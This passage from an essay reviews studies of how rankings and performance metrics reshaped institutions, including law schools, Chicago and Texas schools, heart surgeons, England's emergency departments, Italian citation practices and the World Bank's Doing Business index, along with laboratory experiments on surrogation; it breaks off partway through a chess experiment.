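Sauder and Lancaster also looked for the vicious cycle. They found that when a school's share of high-scoring applicants rose by one percentage point, its later rank improved by about half a place, even after they allowed for its previous rank. They call this a "spiraling effect", but their estimates imply something milder. When a school falls ten places, its share of high-scoring applicants drops by 1.3 percentage points, which lowers its rank by a further 0.6 of a place. In a spiral, each fall would be at least as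 large as the one before, but this second fall is about a sixteenth of the first. The calculation leaves out donors, employers and faculty recruitment, which could add to the effect. However, the half-place estimate does not compare each school with itself over time, so some of it may reflect real strengths that attract good applicants and independently raise the school's rank.

Other studies suggest that many applicants cared less about rankings than deans feared. Credit Slips' *Law School Rankings* (2022), which introduces an analysis of all US law school applications from 1989 to 2017, reports that students care about rankings mainly at the very top (Harvard, Stanford and Yale). Henderson and Morriss's *Student Quality as Measured by LSAT Scores* examined changes in schools' median scores between 1993 and 2004. It found that students will pay extra to attend an elite school, but outside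 the elite they will choose a lower-ranked school if its tuition is lower.

Deans of middling schools may have overestimated how much a fall in the rankings would hurt them. They acted on what they believed applicants would do, so even a mistaken belief could lead them to reorganize their schools.

### One scale for every law school

The second mechanism in *Rankings and Reactivity* is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into quantities on a common scale. U.S. News chose what to count, weighted each item and added up the points. Each school's score was its total as a percentage of the top school's. In an illustration by Sauder and Lancaster, Yale, the top school, earns 22 points and the University of Alabama 10.4, so Alabama scores 47.3. The magazine sorted the schools by score, numbered the top 50 and listed the rest alphabetically within their tiers.

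This procedure leaves out a lot, including, according to the deans' letter, the quality and accessibility of teachers, faculty scholarship, and the diversity of staff and students. Sorting the scores also exaggerates small differences. The scores follow a bell curve, so most schools score near the middle, where the magazine drew several of its dividing lines. Two schools with almost identical scores could end up several places apart or in different tiers.

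People then began to notice these differences and ask about them. A school that had mostly compared itself with others nearby now had an exact position relative to every law school in the country. It could improve in every respect and still fall if others improved faster. In the 2021 conversation, Espeland says this zero-sum competition was a major source of deans' anxiety. Sauder adds that deans had a lot to say about what made their schools special, but their audiences kept returning to the single number.

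Ranking every school by one formula was hardest on those with an unusual purpose. Espeland and Sauder tell of a dean whose school served disadvantaged students and was close to entering a higher tier. The most obvious way to move up was to admit students with higher LSAT scores, but a school that gives a chance to people whom others turn away will usually have many low scorers. The formula used the median score, so almost half of a class could score far below it without lowering it, but that is not much help to a school whose main purpose is to admit such students. The school could have gradually abandoned its mission, without changing its mission statement, by admitting slightly different students each year.

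U.S. News could have grouped schools by mission. Because it did not, Espeland says, schools devoted to public service, or to people the profession had excluded, "were punished for doing a good job". She now thinks the 2007 article underplayed this. Numbers help create what they measure, and here a magazine's formula helped determine what counts as a law school.

A minority of deans welcomed the common scale. One said that a dean could once "pontificate about how great his program was", and that the rankings had made this harder. He compared them to *Consumer Reports*, which tests cars and appliances. He had a point, because applicants had previously relied on a few guidebooks, pre-law advisers and acquaintances, which must have favoured people who already knew lawyers.

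### Scholarships, brochures and job figures

Espeland and Sauder found three main effects on what schools did. They moved money, redefined jobs and manipulated figures.

The money went largely to merit scholarships, often at the expense of need-based ones, because schools wanted a higher median LSAT score. If a class has a median of 158, an extra student who scored 162 can help to raise it, while a poor but promising applicant with 152 cannot. A school concerned with its rank therefore has a reason to offer the scholarship to the first student whether or not she needs it. Higher Ed Dive's summary of the 2016 book says that schools' preference for high scores reduced Black and Latino enrolment and directed more aid to wealthier white and Asian applicants. Interviews can make such a shift plausible, but they cannot measure its size.

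The median LSAT score counted for 12.5% of the total in the 2003 U.S. News formula. Its influence was probably greater, because schools with high scores tended to do well on the other measures too. A 1998 analysis that law schools commissioned found that median LSAT alone could account for 90% of the differences in rank. U.S. News has since changed the formula, and Excess of Democracy (2024), a law professor's blog, puts the weight of LSAT medians at 5%. The pressure on scholarships that administrators described dates from when LSAT medians had more weight.

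Schools also spent much more on marketing, including glossy brochures for the people who filled in the reputation survey. If Schmalbeck was right about how slowly reputations change, much of this money was wasted. Any school that did rise in the rankings because of its brochures pushed another school down.

Career services staff had advised students and built up contacts with employers. The rankings gave them the added task of finding out whether graduates had jobs and getting the reported employment rate as high as possible. Employment nine months after graduation made up 12% of the 2003 formula, almost as much as the LSAT, while the pass rate on the bar exam, which graduates need to practise law, made up 2%. Espeland and Sauder report that many schools moved career-services resources from counselling to tracking placements. Tracking helps a school learn whether it served its graduates well,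 but it leaves staff less time to advise current students.

Some schools went further and gamed the figures. In 2002 Dale Whitman, then acting president of the Association of American Law Schools, listed several methods. Schools encouraged unqualified people to apply so that they could reject them and appear more selective. They kept the first-year class small and later took strong students from other schools. They also temporarily hired their own unemployed graduates to raise the employment rate. Whitman was protesting against these practices and did not measure how common they were. The interviews don't show this either, because people are more willing to describe other schools' tricks than their own.

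### Why schools could not keep the ranking at a distance

Organizations often meet an outside demand on paper and carry on as before. A company might write an elaborate policy to satisfy a regulator, for example, and leave its daily work unchanged. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan made this idea prominent in 1977, and their successors call it decoupling. At law schools, however, the U.S. News ranking and daily work became tightly coupled, so a change in one soon affected the other. This happened even though the schools had good reason to keep them separate, and could have asked one employee to fill in the U.S. News forms and told everyone else to ignore the result.

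Part of the reason is that the formula counted things central to a school's work, such as whom it admitted and whether its graduates found jobs. To raise its median LSAT score, a school had to admit different people or lie about the score, because writing a policy document would not change it.

Sauder and Espeland's *The Discipline of Rankings* (2009) adds a second explanation, based on the philosopher Michel Foucault's account of discipline. In that account, people who know that others may be watching them and comparing them with a norm begin to supervise themselves. A school can prepare for an accreditation visit and relax when the inspectors leave, but it can't relax about a ranking that appears every year and that its own students, alumni and trustees read. According to Sauder and Espeland, these groups used the rankings to challenge administrators' decisions, and administrators had to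 spend time preparing explanations of their school's rank.

Sauder and Espeland call the result internalization, meaning that members of an organization start applying an outside pressure to themselves. Their 2009 article traces it to anxiety, allure and resistance. One reason for anxiety is that deans and administrators had lost their jobs over disappointing ranks, according to Espeland and Sauder, as quoted in Above the Law's *The Real Reason Law School Deans Want al-Qaeda to Attack U.S. News* (2016). Rankings are alluring because schools can also rise, and *Rating the Rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009) mentions champagne and bonuses among schools' reactions. Administrators who have learned how to raise their school's rank may also start to enjoy doing it.

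Resistance is the odd one of the three, because fighting a ranking also means paying attention to it. A dean who wants to discredit the ranking has to learn the formula, follow the results and explain to alumni why a fall from 23rd to 28th means nothing. This takes up a good part of the dean's week and shows alumni once more that the rank is worth arguing about.

People can supervise themselves by a standard they consider stupid. Prospective students, however, seem to have accepted the rankings more fully than deans did. According to the publisher's account of *Engines of Anxiety*, they treated rankings as expressions of their own abilities and flaws, and often saw rejection from a first-tier school as a personal failure. This is much closer to value capture, although the students also had practical reasons to care about rank, because law firms used it to screen job candidates.

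Several publications rank business schools, which makes them a useful comparison with law schools. Business school administrators told Sauder and Espeland that they also saw gaming and shifts in spending, but that small changes in rank mattered less than at law schools and they kept more control over their reputations. When the lists disagree, a school can point to the one that ranks it highest, and outsiders have more reason to doubt them all. The comparison rests on only 30 interviews and the two fields differ in other ways, but it suggests that a metric's influence depends partly on having no competitors.

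### Sceptics who reorganized their schools

Most of the administrators thought the rankings did more harm than good, and one compared them to a "cockroach infestation". Even so, their institutions' goals had changed more than their own convictions had. Many of them moved scholarship money, rewrote job descriptions and weighed admissions decisions with the next ranking in mind.

The evidence for institutional change is fairly strong. Espeland says that candidates for deanships had to answer questions about the rankings, or about the school's reputation, and were expected to bring a plan. An institution that chooses its leaders partly by their plans for the ranking has adopted a goal that an optimizer can measure, whatever those leaders say in private. Scholarship budgets and the duties of career-services staff also suggest institutional change, and they are harder to dismiss as being for show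 than a sentence in a strategic plan.

The deans mostly described rank as a means to other ends. One said that in a competitive environment it would be stupid not to do what helped the ranking, because a bad rank would bring worse students. He wanted a higher rank so that the school would have better students and its students would have more opportunities. Even the dean who liked the rankings denied that they had changed anyone's goals: "Our job and our career goals haven't changed, but now we have metrics." Taken at face value, these accounts describe people who shifted their effort while their goals stayed the same, much like the worker in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

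The phrase "better students" may be misleading, though, because it could mean people who will make good lawyers or people with higher LSAT scores. A dean who has spent years raising a median LSAT score may no longer notice the difference. Nguyen's application capture would look like this, because the stated aim stays the same while the metric determines what counts as meeting it. The interviews can't rule this out, and Espeland and Sauder could not observe what the same deans would do without the ranking, since most of their interviews took place long before some law schools began boycotting it in 2022.

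The law schools are good evidence for one part of the gradual-disempowerment argument. They were staffed entirely by people, yet they changed direction even though most of their leaders objected, and the objections did little to slow the change. This is a reason to doubt that human staff will resist a bad metric effectively. But much of the pressure came from other people. Espeland describes a "weird reversal of power", in which applicants, individually among the least powerful people in legal education, forced deans to follow the ranking by using it to choose schools. Deans tried to resist and failed because they could not control those choices. They lost influence to applicants, trustees and the people running a magazine, all of whom could in principle have changed their minds.

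The scepticism may also have been temporary. Many of the deans in the study had known law schools before the rankings, while their successors took the job knowing it involved rankings. Sauder says it is an open empirical question whether newer deans question the rankings less. He had already seen signs of a change among the associate deans who had to produce the admissions and employment figures. They knew colleagues who had been fired because their numbers were too low, and people who were good at managing numbers were taking over such posts. Law schools could therefore come to value their rank through hiring and retirement, even if no dean changed their mind.

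## Statistical studies of schools, hospitals, universities and governments

The law school deans could explain why they had moved scholarship money, but they could not know what their schools would have become without the ranking, or what happened to the applicants they turned away. Statistical records cover thousands of classrooms and millions of patients, including people whom an institution avoided. Researchers can use these records to find out whether a metric saved lives or lowered wages, but the records contain almost nothing about what the people involved wanted.

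### Estimating what would have happened otherwise

If a state starts publishing the death rates of surgeons' patients and more patients then survive, the cause may be the publicity, better drugs or healthier patients. Researchers therefore need to estimate what would have happened without the metric. They do this by comparing the results with those from other years, other places or cases on the other side of a threshold, and they often combine these comparisons.

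Comparing an institution with its own past, as Sauder and Lancaster did with law schools, rules out lasting differences between institutions as an explanation, but does not by itself rule out changes that affect all of them. Adding a comparison with places that never adopted the metric helps rule out such changes. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania in November 1992. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly patients in those two states with elderly patients elsewhere. The table gives average hospital spending on each patient in the year before admission, a rough indication of how ill the patient already was.

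| Patients | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, all other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
| Heart attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart attack patients, all other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |

Bypass patients' earlier spending fell by 7.0% in New York and Pennsylvania and rose by 0.1% elsewhere, a difference of about 7 percentage points. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. Heart attack patients show almost no such gap. Surgeons can choose whom to operate on but not who has a heart attack, so the gap arose because surgeons in the two states had started operating on healthier patients, not because old people there had become healthier. The method assumes that nothing else changed in those two states alone at the same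 time. The result also depends on which states are used for comparison. In three neighbouring states the figure for bypass patients fell by 1.6%, which would shrink the gap to about 5 points.

Researchers can also compare schools close to a required minimum pass rate with schools well above it. If the minimum is 35%, a school that expects 36% of its pupils to pass is at much greater risk of missing it than one that expects 60%. If the state raises the minimum every year, a school that was safe can become at risk even if nothing about the school has changed. When hospitals hurry patients through to meet a time limit, departures cluster just before the limit, and researchers can compare this cluster with the smooth curve they would expect if no limit existed.

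### Cheating in Chicago classrooms

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers and administrators who had tampered with tests in Chicago's public schools. They had every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on a standard multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000, from more than 40,000 classes.

An adult who changes pupils' wrong answers after a test leaves evidence in both the scores and the answers. The class's scores jump, then stall or fall the next year, because the pupils never learned the material. To measure this pattern, Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's gain from 0 to 1 against other classes, squared the rank, and added the square of one minus the rank of the same pupils' gain a year later. A class whose gain is at the 95th percentile one year and the 5th the next gets about 1.8, while a class at the median in both years gets 0.5. They also looked for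 blocks of identical answers from many pupils, and for classes that missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

Neither odd answers nor large swings in scores prove cheating, since classes can have lucky years. In classes with ordinary-looking answers, the two are only weakly related, but large swings suddenly become common among the classes with the strangest answers. Jacob and Levitt count that excess as cheating and find it in 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms a year, depending on where they set the cut-offs.

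*Catching Cheating Teachers* (2003) describes how the school district let the researchers check the method with an experiment in 2002. The district retested more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the ordinary test, under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. The table shows reading gains since the previous spring, in points on the test's scale. The average gain across the whole district was 14.3.

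| Classrooms | Gain on the ordinary test | Gain on the retest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Large gains but ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The classes suspected of cheating lost more than half their test score gains within a few weeks. The classes Jacob and Levitt had identified as well taught kept all of theirs, so the method can distinguish good teachers from dishonest ones.

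The study also found that cheating rose in classes with weaker earlier results when Chicago attached penalties to low scores. From 1996 the city put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils read at the national norm, and soon afterwards it began holding back pupils in certain grades who missed a minimum score. In classes whose earlier results were one standard deviation below average, each policy raised the estimated rate of cheating on a given test by between 0.4 and 0.7 percentage points, compared with an overall rate of 1.1%. Classes with strong earlier results showed no significant change. The threat of closing and restaffing schools was enough to increase cheating, since the district did not do this to any elementary school on probation during those years.

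The method's main weakness is that it catches only blatant cases. When Jacob and Levitt simulated cheating by correcting six answers for half of a class, they detected it less than 60% of the time. They also could not follow individual teachers from year to year, or tell whether a teacher, a principal or a test coordinator had altered the sheets. The true rate is therefore uncertain and probably higher than 5%, but these limits do not undermine the finding that cheating increased where the stakes rose.

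### Pupils near the pass mark

Teachers can also respond to a pass-rate target without cheating, by choosing which pupils to help. The pass rate rises if a pupil just below the pass mark moves above it, but not if a much weaker pupil improves and still fails, or if a pupil who would have passed anyway does better.

In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach studied test scores in Chicago after the 1996 reform and again after the federal No Child Left Behind Act, which from 2002 required every state to rate schools by pass rates. They compared pupils tested under the new rules with earlier pupils who had started from similar scores. Reading and maths scores rose for pupils in the middle of the distribution but not for the weakest. The pass mark was harder to reach in some grades and years than in others, and the pattern of gains suggested that teachers focused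 on pupils close to it. Nobody recorded how teachers spent their time, so this is an inference from scores, and successive cohorts may differ in ways that earlier scores do not capture.

### School ratings and later earnings in Texas

Higher scores do pupils little good if they have learned only to pass the test. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), Deming, Cohodes and colleagues followed 887,713 Texas students from their first year of high school, in the mid to late 1990s, to age 25. Texas rated schools by the share of tenth graders who passed exams in reading, writing and maths, and the student group and subject with the lowest pass rate determined a school's rating. Local newspapers printed the ratings in full-page spreads, and principals believed their jobs depended on the results.

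The minimum pass rate for an acceptable rating rose by 5 points a year, from 25% in 1995 to 50% in 2000. Suppose a school's weakest group had a predicted pass rate of 35%, give or take 2.5 points. The school would have had an even chance of an acceptable rating in 1997, when the minimum was 35%, and very little chance in 1998, when it was 40%. Deming and colleagues compared students in the same school whose year groups faced different risks of the school missing an acceptable rating. They did the same for schools close to earning a high rating, called Recognized.

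The pressure mostly affected students who had failed an exam in eighth grade, about 37% of the sample. The table shows the estimated effect of each kind of pressure on these students.

| Outcome for students who had failed an eighth-grade exam | School at risk of the lowest rating | School close to a high rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Completed a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
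| Annual earnings at 25 | +$298 | −$748 |

Only 10% of these students went to a four-year college, so an effect of nearly 2 percentage points is large. Their average earnings at 25 were about $14,000, so the loss of $748 is about 5% of a year's income. Stronger students gained or lost little.

Deming and colleagues explain the contrast by the easiest way each kind of school could improve its rating. Schools in danger of the lowest rating were large and had many failing students, so they could escape it only by teaching many students more maths. Their students did take more maths courses, including some beyond the level of the exam. Schools hoping for a high rating were about half the size and had far fewer weak students, so they could improve their results by moving a few of these students into special education, where their scores did not count. Weak students in those schools became 2.4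 percentage points more likely to enter special education, which more than doubled the usual rate, and they earned fewer maths credits.

The data fit this explanation well. When Deming and colleagues controlled for special education status, the harm to weak students disappeared. This is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the reclassified students may have differed in other ways. A larger limitation is that every school in the study was under the same rating system. The study therefore compares schools under more pressure with schools under less, and cannot show whether Texas students as a whole did better than they would have without ratings.

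The gains for weak students are compatible with the results from Chicago, because in both places schools helped the students whose improvement would count. The weak group contained more than a third of all students, so it included many who were within reach of the pass mark. The pupils for whom Neal and Schanzenbach found no gain were the least advanced in a big-city system.

### Report cards for heart surgeons

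Surgeons can lower their published death rate by operating better or by operating on healthier people. In an invented example, a hospital has 100 moderately ill patients, of whom 2% die after surgery, and 20 severely ill patients, of whom 10% die with surgery and 20% without it. If the surgeons operate on everyone, four patients die and the published death rate is 3.3%. If they turn away the severely ill, the published rate falls to 2%, but six patients die, four of them without surgery.

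New York and Pennsylvania adjusted the death rates in their report cards for patients' known illnesses, which should have removed most of the reason to avoid sicker patients. But surgeons can see things that the databases don't record, such as how severe a patient's diabetes is. Surgeons who did few operations a year also had reason to fear that two or three unlucky deaths would put them at the bottom of the list. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

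Their own estimates, based on Medicare records for 1987 to 1994, are consistent with the survey. After further adjustments, bypass patients in the two states were about 4% to 5% less ill than expected from the trend elsewhere. Heart attack patients also became 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points more likely to have a bypass within a year, compared with an average of 13.1%, and the whole increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. According to the University of Bristol's summary of the study, severely ill patients received less effective treatments, which the report cards did not cover.

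Dranove and colleagues also found that severely ill heart attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which were probably better equipped to treat them. Even so, costs rose and patients' health got worse overall, particularly among the sickest. Earlier studies of New York had credited the report cards with dramatic improvements, but most of them examined only patients who had surgery, so they would have counted the hospital in the example as a success.

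The weakest part of the study is its measure of illness. About 70% of heart attack patients had no hospital spending in the previous year, so the measure can't distinguish a fit 70-year-old from a frail one who had stayed out of hospital. The records also stop in 1994, and report cards might have done more good after hospitals had time to improve. Dranove and colleagues limit their conclusion to the short run.

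### England's four-hour emergency target

In 2004 the English health service began requiring hospitals to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government later reduced this to 95%. According to the NBER paper *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, managers risked being fired if their hospitals did badly. Doctors had good reason to dislike the target, because the time limit was the same however ill a patient was, and a doctor with ten minutes left may admit a patient just to meet it.

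In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) used the spike in departures just before four hours to estimate how long patients would have stayed without the four-hour target. The target shortened the visits it affected by 21 minutes. It also distorted medical decisions, leading doctors to order more treatment and admit more patients. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14%.

Over a longer period the proportional effect is smaller, because more patients die of other causes. The Institute for Fiscal Studies summary *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* reports that deaths within a year fell from 9% to 8.7% of affected patients. With about five million such patients a year, that is about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. The extra care cost about as much per year of healthy life gained as treatments that the health service routinely funds.

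Of the studies in this group, this one gives the best evidence that a crude target can do a great deal of good. But the target applied to the whole country, so there were no unaffected hospitals to compare, and Gruber and colleagues used a smooth curve to estimate what would have happened without it. If that curve is wrong, so are the 21-minute figure and, to some extent, the 14% figure. Hospitals also recorded their own waiting times, and some may have understated them, though deaths are hard to misreport.

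It is less certain why the target saved lives. Gruber and colleagues credit shorter waits, because deaths fell more in patient groups whose waits had shortened most, but not in those whose admissions had risen most. In a column for VoxEU, an economics website, they acknowledge that these comparisons are not causal. *Making the Case for the Four-Hour Standard*, a PoliticsHome briefing in favour of the target, cites Australian studies in which time limits were also associated with lower mortality. It adds that English emergency departments have missed the standard since 2015, so a target backed by threats to managers' jobs evidently could not keep waits down indefinitely.

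The two hospital metrics differ in whether staff can choose which patients count. A surgeon can decline a patient, who then doesn't appear in the surgeon's figures, but an emergency department has to deal with everybody who arrives, and all of them count. Some of the emergency staff's responses were still wasteful, but the main way to meet the target was to see people sooner. The same difference appeared within Texas's school rating system, which did harm where schools could meet their target by changing who counted and did good where they had to teach more people.

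### Citations in Italy and research assessment in Britain

From 2011, Italian rules made academic promotion depend partly on bibliometric indicators, which are counts based on publications and citations. A researcher could improve her chances of promotion by doing work that others wanted to cite, by citing herself, or by joining colleagues who agreed to cite one another. Chinese universities for years paid researchers cash for papers.

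Such arrangements between individuals are hard to document, so *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, 2019) studied whole countries. It measured inwardness, the share of a country's citations that comes from the country itself. If Italian papers receive 1,000 citations and 250 come from papers with at least one author in Italy, Italy's inwardness is 25%. The study covered the G10 group of rich countries from 2000 to 2016. In the years after the new rules, Italy's inwardness moved away from the common trend and became the highest among the European countries, both overall and in most research fields.

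Baccini and colleagues consider widespread strategic citation the most likely explanation. Italy's evaluation agency saw the same years as a success, with universities gradually converging on higher standards. Baccini and colleagues replied in Times Higher Education that the sharp rise in Italian citation impact was "in essence, a mirage". The timing and the comparison with other countries support their view. But *How Bibliometrics Incentivize Self-Citation* (Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, 2020) counts any citation between two papers that share a country, so a country's figure can also rise because its researchers collaborate more with one another or move into the same topics. The national total doesn't show which researchers changed their habits, or why.

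Marco Seeber and colleagues, in *Self-Citations as Strategic Response to the Use of Metrics for Career Decisions* (2019), followed 886 Italian scientists from 2002 to 2014. Self-citation rose strongly after the rules for career decisions changed, mainly among those with the most to gain, namely assistant and associate professors and people with relatively few citations. A general change in Italian science would not easily explain why the rise was concentrated in these groups.

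Every few years, Britain's Research Assessment Exercise graded university departments, and public research funding depended on the grades. The criteria changed several times, which makes the British record unusually informative. Henk Moed's *UK Research Assessment Exercises* (2008) examined almost 20 years of British publications. Before the 1992 exercise, which asked for total publication counts, British scientists substantially increased their output of articles. When the announced emphasis shifted from quantity to quality for the 1996 exercise, they gradually published more in journals with high citation rates. Before the 2001 exercise, universities increased the number of staff who counted as active researchers, apparently by getting colleagues to co-author papers, since their combined output did not rise.

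Moed had no comparison group and interpreted national totals after the fact, so other causes may have contributed to each change. He also found a slight rise in the overall citation impact of British research, and some of the response may have been real improvement. But British researchers' behaviour seems to have changed whenever the criteria did. If a decade of counting papers had taught them to value output for its own sake, they would have had less reason to change when the exercise stopped rewarding it.

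### Governments and the Doing Business index

From 2003 the World Bank published *Doing Business*, an annual report on the rules that small and medium-sized companies face, such as the steps needed to register a property or pay taxes. It grew from 5 indicators for 133 countries to 12 for 190, according to the World Bank's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*. The Bank combined ten of the twelve into a single ranking of countries by ease of doing business. It had no authority over any country's business law and attached no automatic reward to a high rank.

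*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) concludes that states changed their regulations because the World Bank publicly ranked them on ease of doing business, and that some reorganized parts of their bureaucracy to improve their rank. It combines data on regulation and media coverage with a survey experiment and a case study of India. In the experiment, a country's rank influenced how professional investors judged its prospects, so governments that wanted foreign investment had good reason to care about it. India organized an effort across several ministries and openly aimed for the top 50. It rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition of the ranking to 63rd in the 2020 edition.

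There is stronger evidence that the World Bank's "Doing Business" rankings led governments to change their rules than that they improved conditions for business. Governments choose when to reform, and one that wants to rise in the ranking may also favor business for other reasons. Sandefur and Wadhwa, in *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, note that the Bank boasted of countries designing reforms to improve their rank. In 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, told the Wall Street Journal that the Bank had manipulated the index to the disadvantage of Chile's socialist government, and then withdrew the claim. Sandefur and Wadhwa doubted that there was a conspiracy but still didn't find the rankings credible, because changes in the Bank's method could move a country up or down when its laws had hardly changed.

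Three years later, an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale found manipulation in the 2018 edition, where the data for China were wrong, and in the 2020 edition, where the affected countries included Saudi Arabia. The World Bank's *Statement on Release of Investigation into Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018* (2021) made the findings public. The Bank had already corrected China's rank in the 2018 edition from 78th to 85th.

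Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reports investigators' finding that the office of the Bank's president, Jim Kim, had pressed for changes to the method that would raise China's score, "presumably at the direction of" Kim. The Bank was then seeking more capital from its member countries, and China's support was important. The findings also implicated Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive and by 2021 head of the International Monetary Fund, who said that she disagreed "fundamentally" with them. The World Bank (2021) ended the Doing Business report on the day it released the investigation.

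In Chicago and Italy, the people being evaluated corrupted the figures, but at the World Bank the pressure reached the people who produced them. The ranking mattered so much to governments that the Bank's leaders could gain by adjusting it. We would expect this from Campbell's law, but an outsider who studied only countries' reforms would have missed it. The index ended because staff reported the irregularities and the board commissioned an outside inquiry, so human oversight worked, though rather late.

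### Pressure, outcomes and motives

The studies give little evidence that pressure to meet a metric is harmful in itself. English hospital managers could lose their jobs for missing the four-hour target, and patients benefited. In Texas, the schools that harmed their weakest students were those competing for a distinction, although schools in danger of the lowest rating faced a harsher threat. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts such differences. However, none of the studies varies how much humans take part in the work, so they test only the first half of the claim that stronger optimization with less human participation makes things worse.

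These studies provide even less evidence about goals, since nearly all their records come from years when the reward was in place. Economists usually assume that people were responding to the reward and look no further, because that is enough to explain the data.

Some details support incentives as the explanation. In the Chicago classrooms where cheating occurred, teachers were less likely to alter the answer sheets of pupils whose scores did not count in official reports. Italian scientists with promotions ahead of them increased their self-citations most. These people apparently understood how the numbers were used and how they could benefit from them. But these details show little about their colleagues. Jacob and Levitt found no cheating in about 95% of Chicago classrooms, and many of those teachers must have prepared their pupils honestly. If any of them gradually came to see a good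 score as what it means to teach a child well, their answer sheets would look exactly like those of teachers who did not.

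## Laboratory experiments on confusing the measure with the goal

Surrogation means confusing a measure with the goal it stands for. For example, a manager who sets out to satisfy customers surrogates if she comes to think that their survey score is their satisfaction. The answer sheets from Chicago could not show whether an honest teacher still distinguished a good score from good teaching. Accounting researchers have studied surrogation in laboratory experiments, where they can pay one group for a score and another a flat sum, give both the same decisions, and then take the payment away.

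These experiments are the most direct test of whether a measure has replaced a goal in someone's thinking. But they mostly find changes in what people believe or notice, which take some care to distinguish from changes in what they want.

### Pay tied to a single measure

*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) introduced the term surrogation for confusing a measure with the goal, and tested for the effect in two experiments on managerial decisions. Its prediction came from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick's theory of attribute substitution, which holds that people facing a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. For example, a manager trying to judge "Will this please our customers?" may instead answer "Will this raise the survey score?" People make this switch only when the real quality is difficult to judge, a substitute comes readily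 to mind, and they don't consciously reject it.

A test of surrogation has to separate confusion from self-interest. Suppose a hotel chain wants satisfied guests and surveys them at checkout. A manager can either renovate the lobby, which would raise the survey score by 8 points but hardly improve anyone's stay, or make the rooms quieter, which would raise it by 5 points but please guests far more. If she earns a bonus for each point, she may choose the lobby without being confused. If she earns no bonus, choosing the lobby suggests that she has mistaken the score for the goal. The same choice is stronger evidence if a higher score costs her money.

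Choi and colleagues found that surrogation persisted when they removed the incentive or changed it so that maximizing the measure had a cost. It was strongest among participants paid on a single measure of the strategic aim, and weaker among those paid on several. This may be because several measures sometimes give conflicting results, which reminds people that none of them is the goal. Business school administrators described a similar effect of having several rankings to Sauder and Espeland, although mainly on outsiders.

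Pay is not necessary for the effect. In later experiments, Tayler and three other researchers found that managers confused a measure with the goal merely because they received the measure, even after hearing that it counted no more towards their pay than other measures.

*The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) is a smaller study that shows how easily an experiment can fail to separate confusion from self-interest. Akinyele recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small amounts for short tasks. Each played the general manager of a city's water treatment plant and chose one of nine cheaper ways to treat the water. All nine met the official standard but might lower the water's quality, and the scenario warned that poorer water could seriously affect very old, very young or sick residents.

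Every participant received $2.50. Half also received a fixed $5, while the others received a bonus of 20% of the plant's savings, converted from an invented currency. Akinyele also varied how the scenario described the city council. In the "control-dominant" version, the council wanted the largest savings regardless of warnings, and in the "flexibility-dominant" version, it took warnings into account. The table shows the average choice on the nine-step scale, where a higher number means more surrogation by Akinyele's definition.

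| Pay | Control-dominant council | Flexibility-dominant council |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 4.85 | 4.26 |
| Bonus for savings | 7.20 | 6.76 |

The bonus raised the average choice from 4.56 to 6.98, a large and statistically significant difference. The council's culture made no significant difference, but with only 20 people in each of the four groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

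Akinyele interprets the first result as surrogation, but the bonus paid participants directly for choosing larger savings, and no real resident would drink the water. A participant who understood that savings were not the plant's whole purpose could still have chosen them for the money, like the worker in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, whose preferences never change. The study did not remove the bonus and ask the same people to choose again, so it replicates the effect of pay on choices but not the confusion that Choi and colleagues tried to isolate.

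### A withdrawal test with chess players

The best-documented experiment does include a withdrawal. *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation Through Narrative Reporting* (Bentley, 2019) used chess because it has both a crude measure and a good one. The crude measure is the material count, which compares the pieces each side has left but ignores their positions. The good one is a chess engine's score, which accounts for both.

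Experienced players looked at boards, each shown with its material count, and bet on whether white or black would win. *Let Me Explain!*, an article Bentley co-wrote for practitioners in *Strategic Finance*, describes two of these games. In one, the engine score was 4.34 and the material count was 4, so the leading side was ahead in pieces. In the other, the engine score was 4.36 but the material count was 0, so the lead came entirely from position. A good player should bet about the same on both, so Bentley measured bias as the average bet on games with a material advantage minus the average bet on games with a positional one.

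The experiment had three phases of ten boards each:

1. Players bet on their own behalf, which gave a baseline.
2. They bet on behalf of a boss, who compared four players at a time and divided a bonus among them. The boss saw the bets and the material counts, but not the boards, the engine scores or the results.
3. They bet on their own behalf again.

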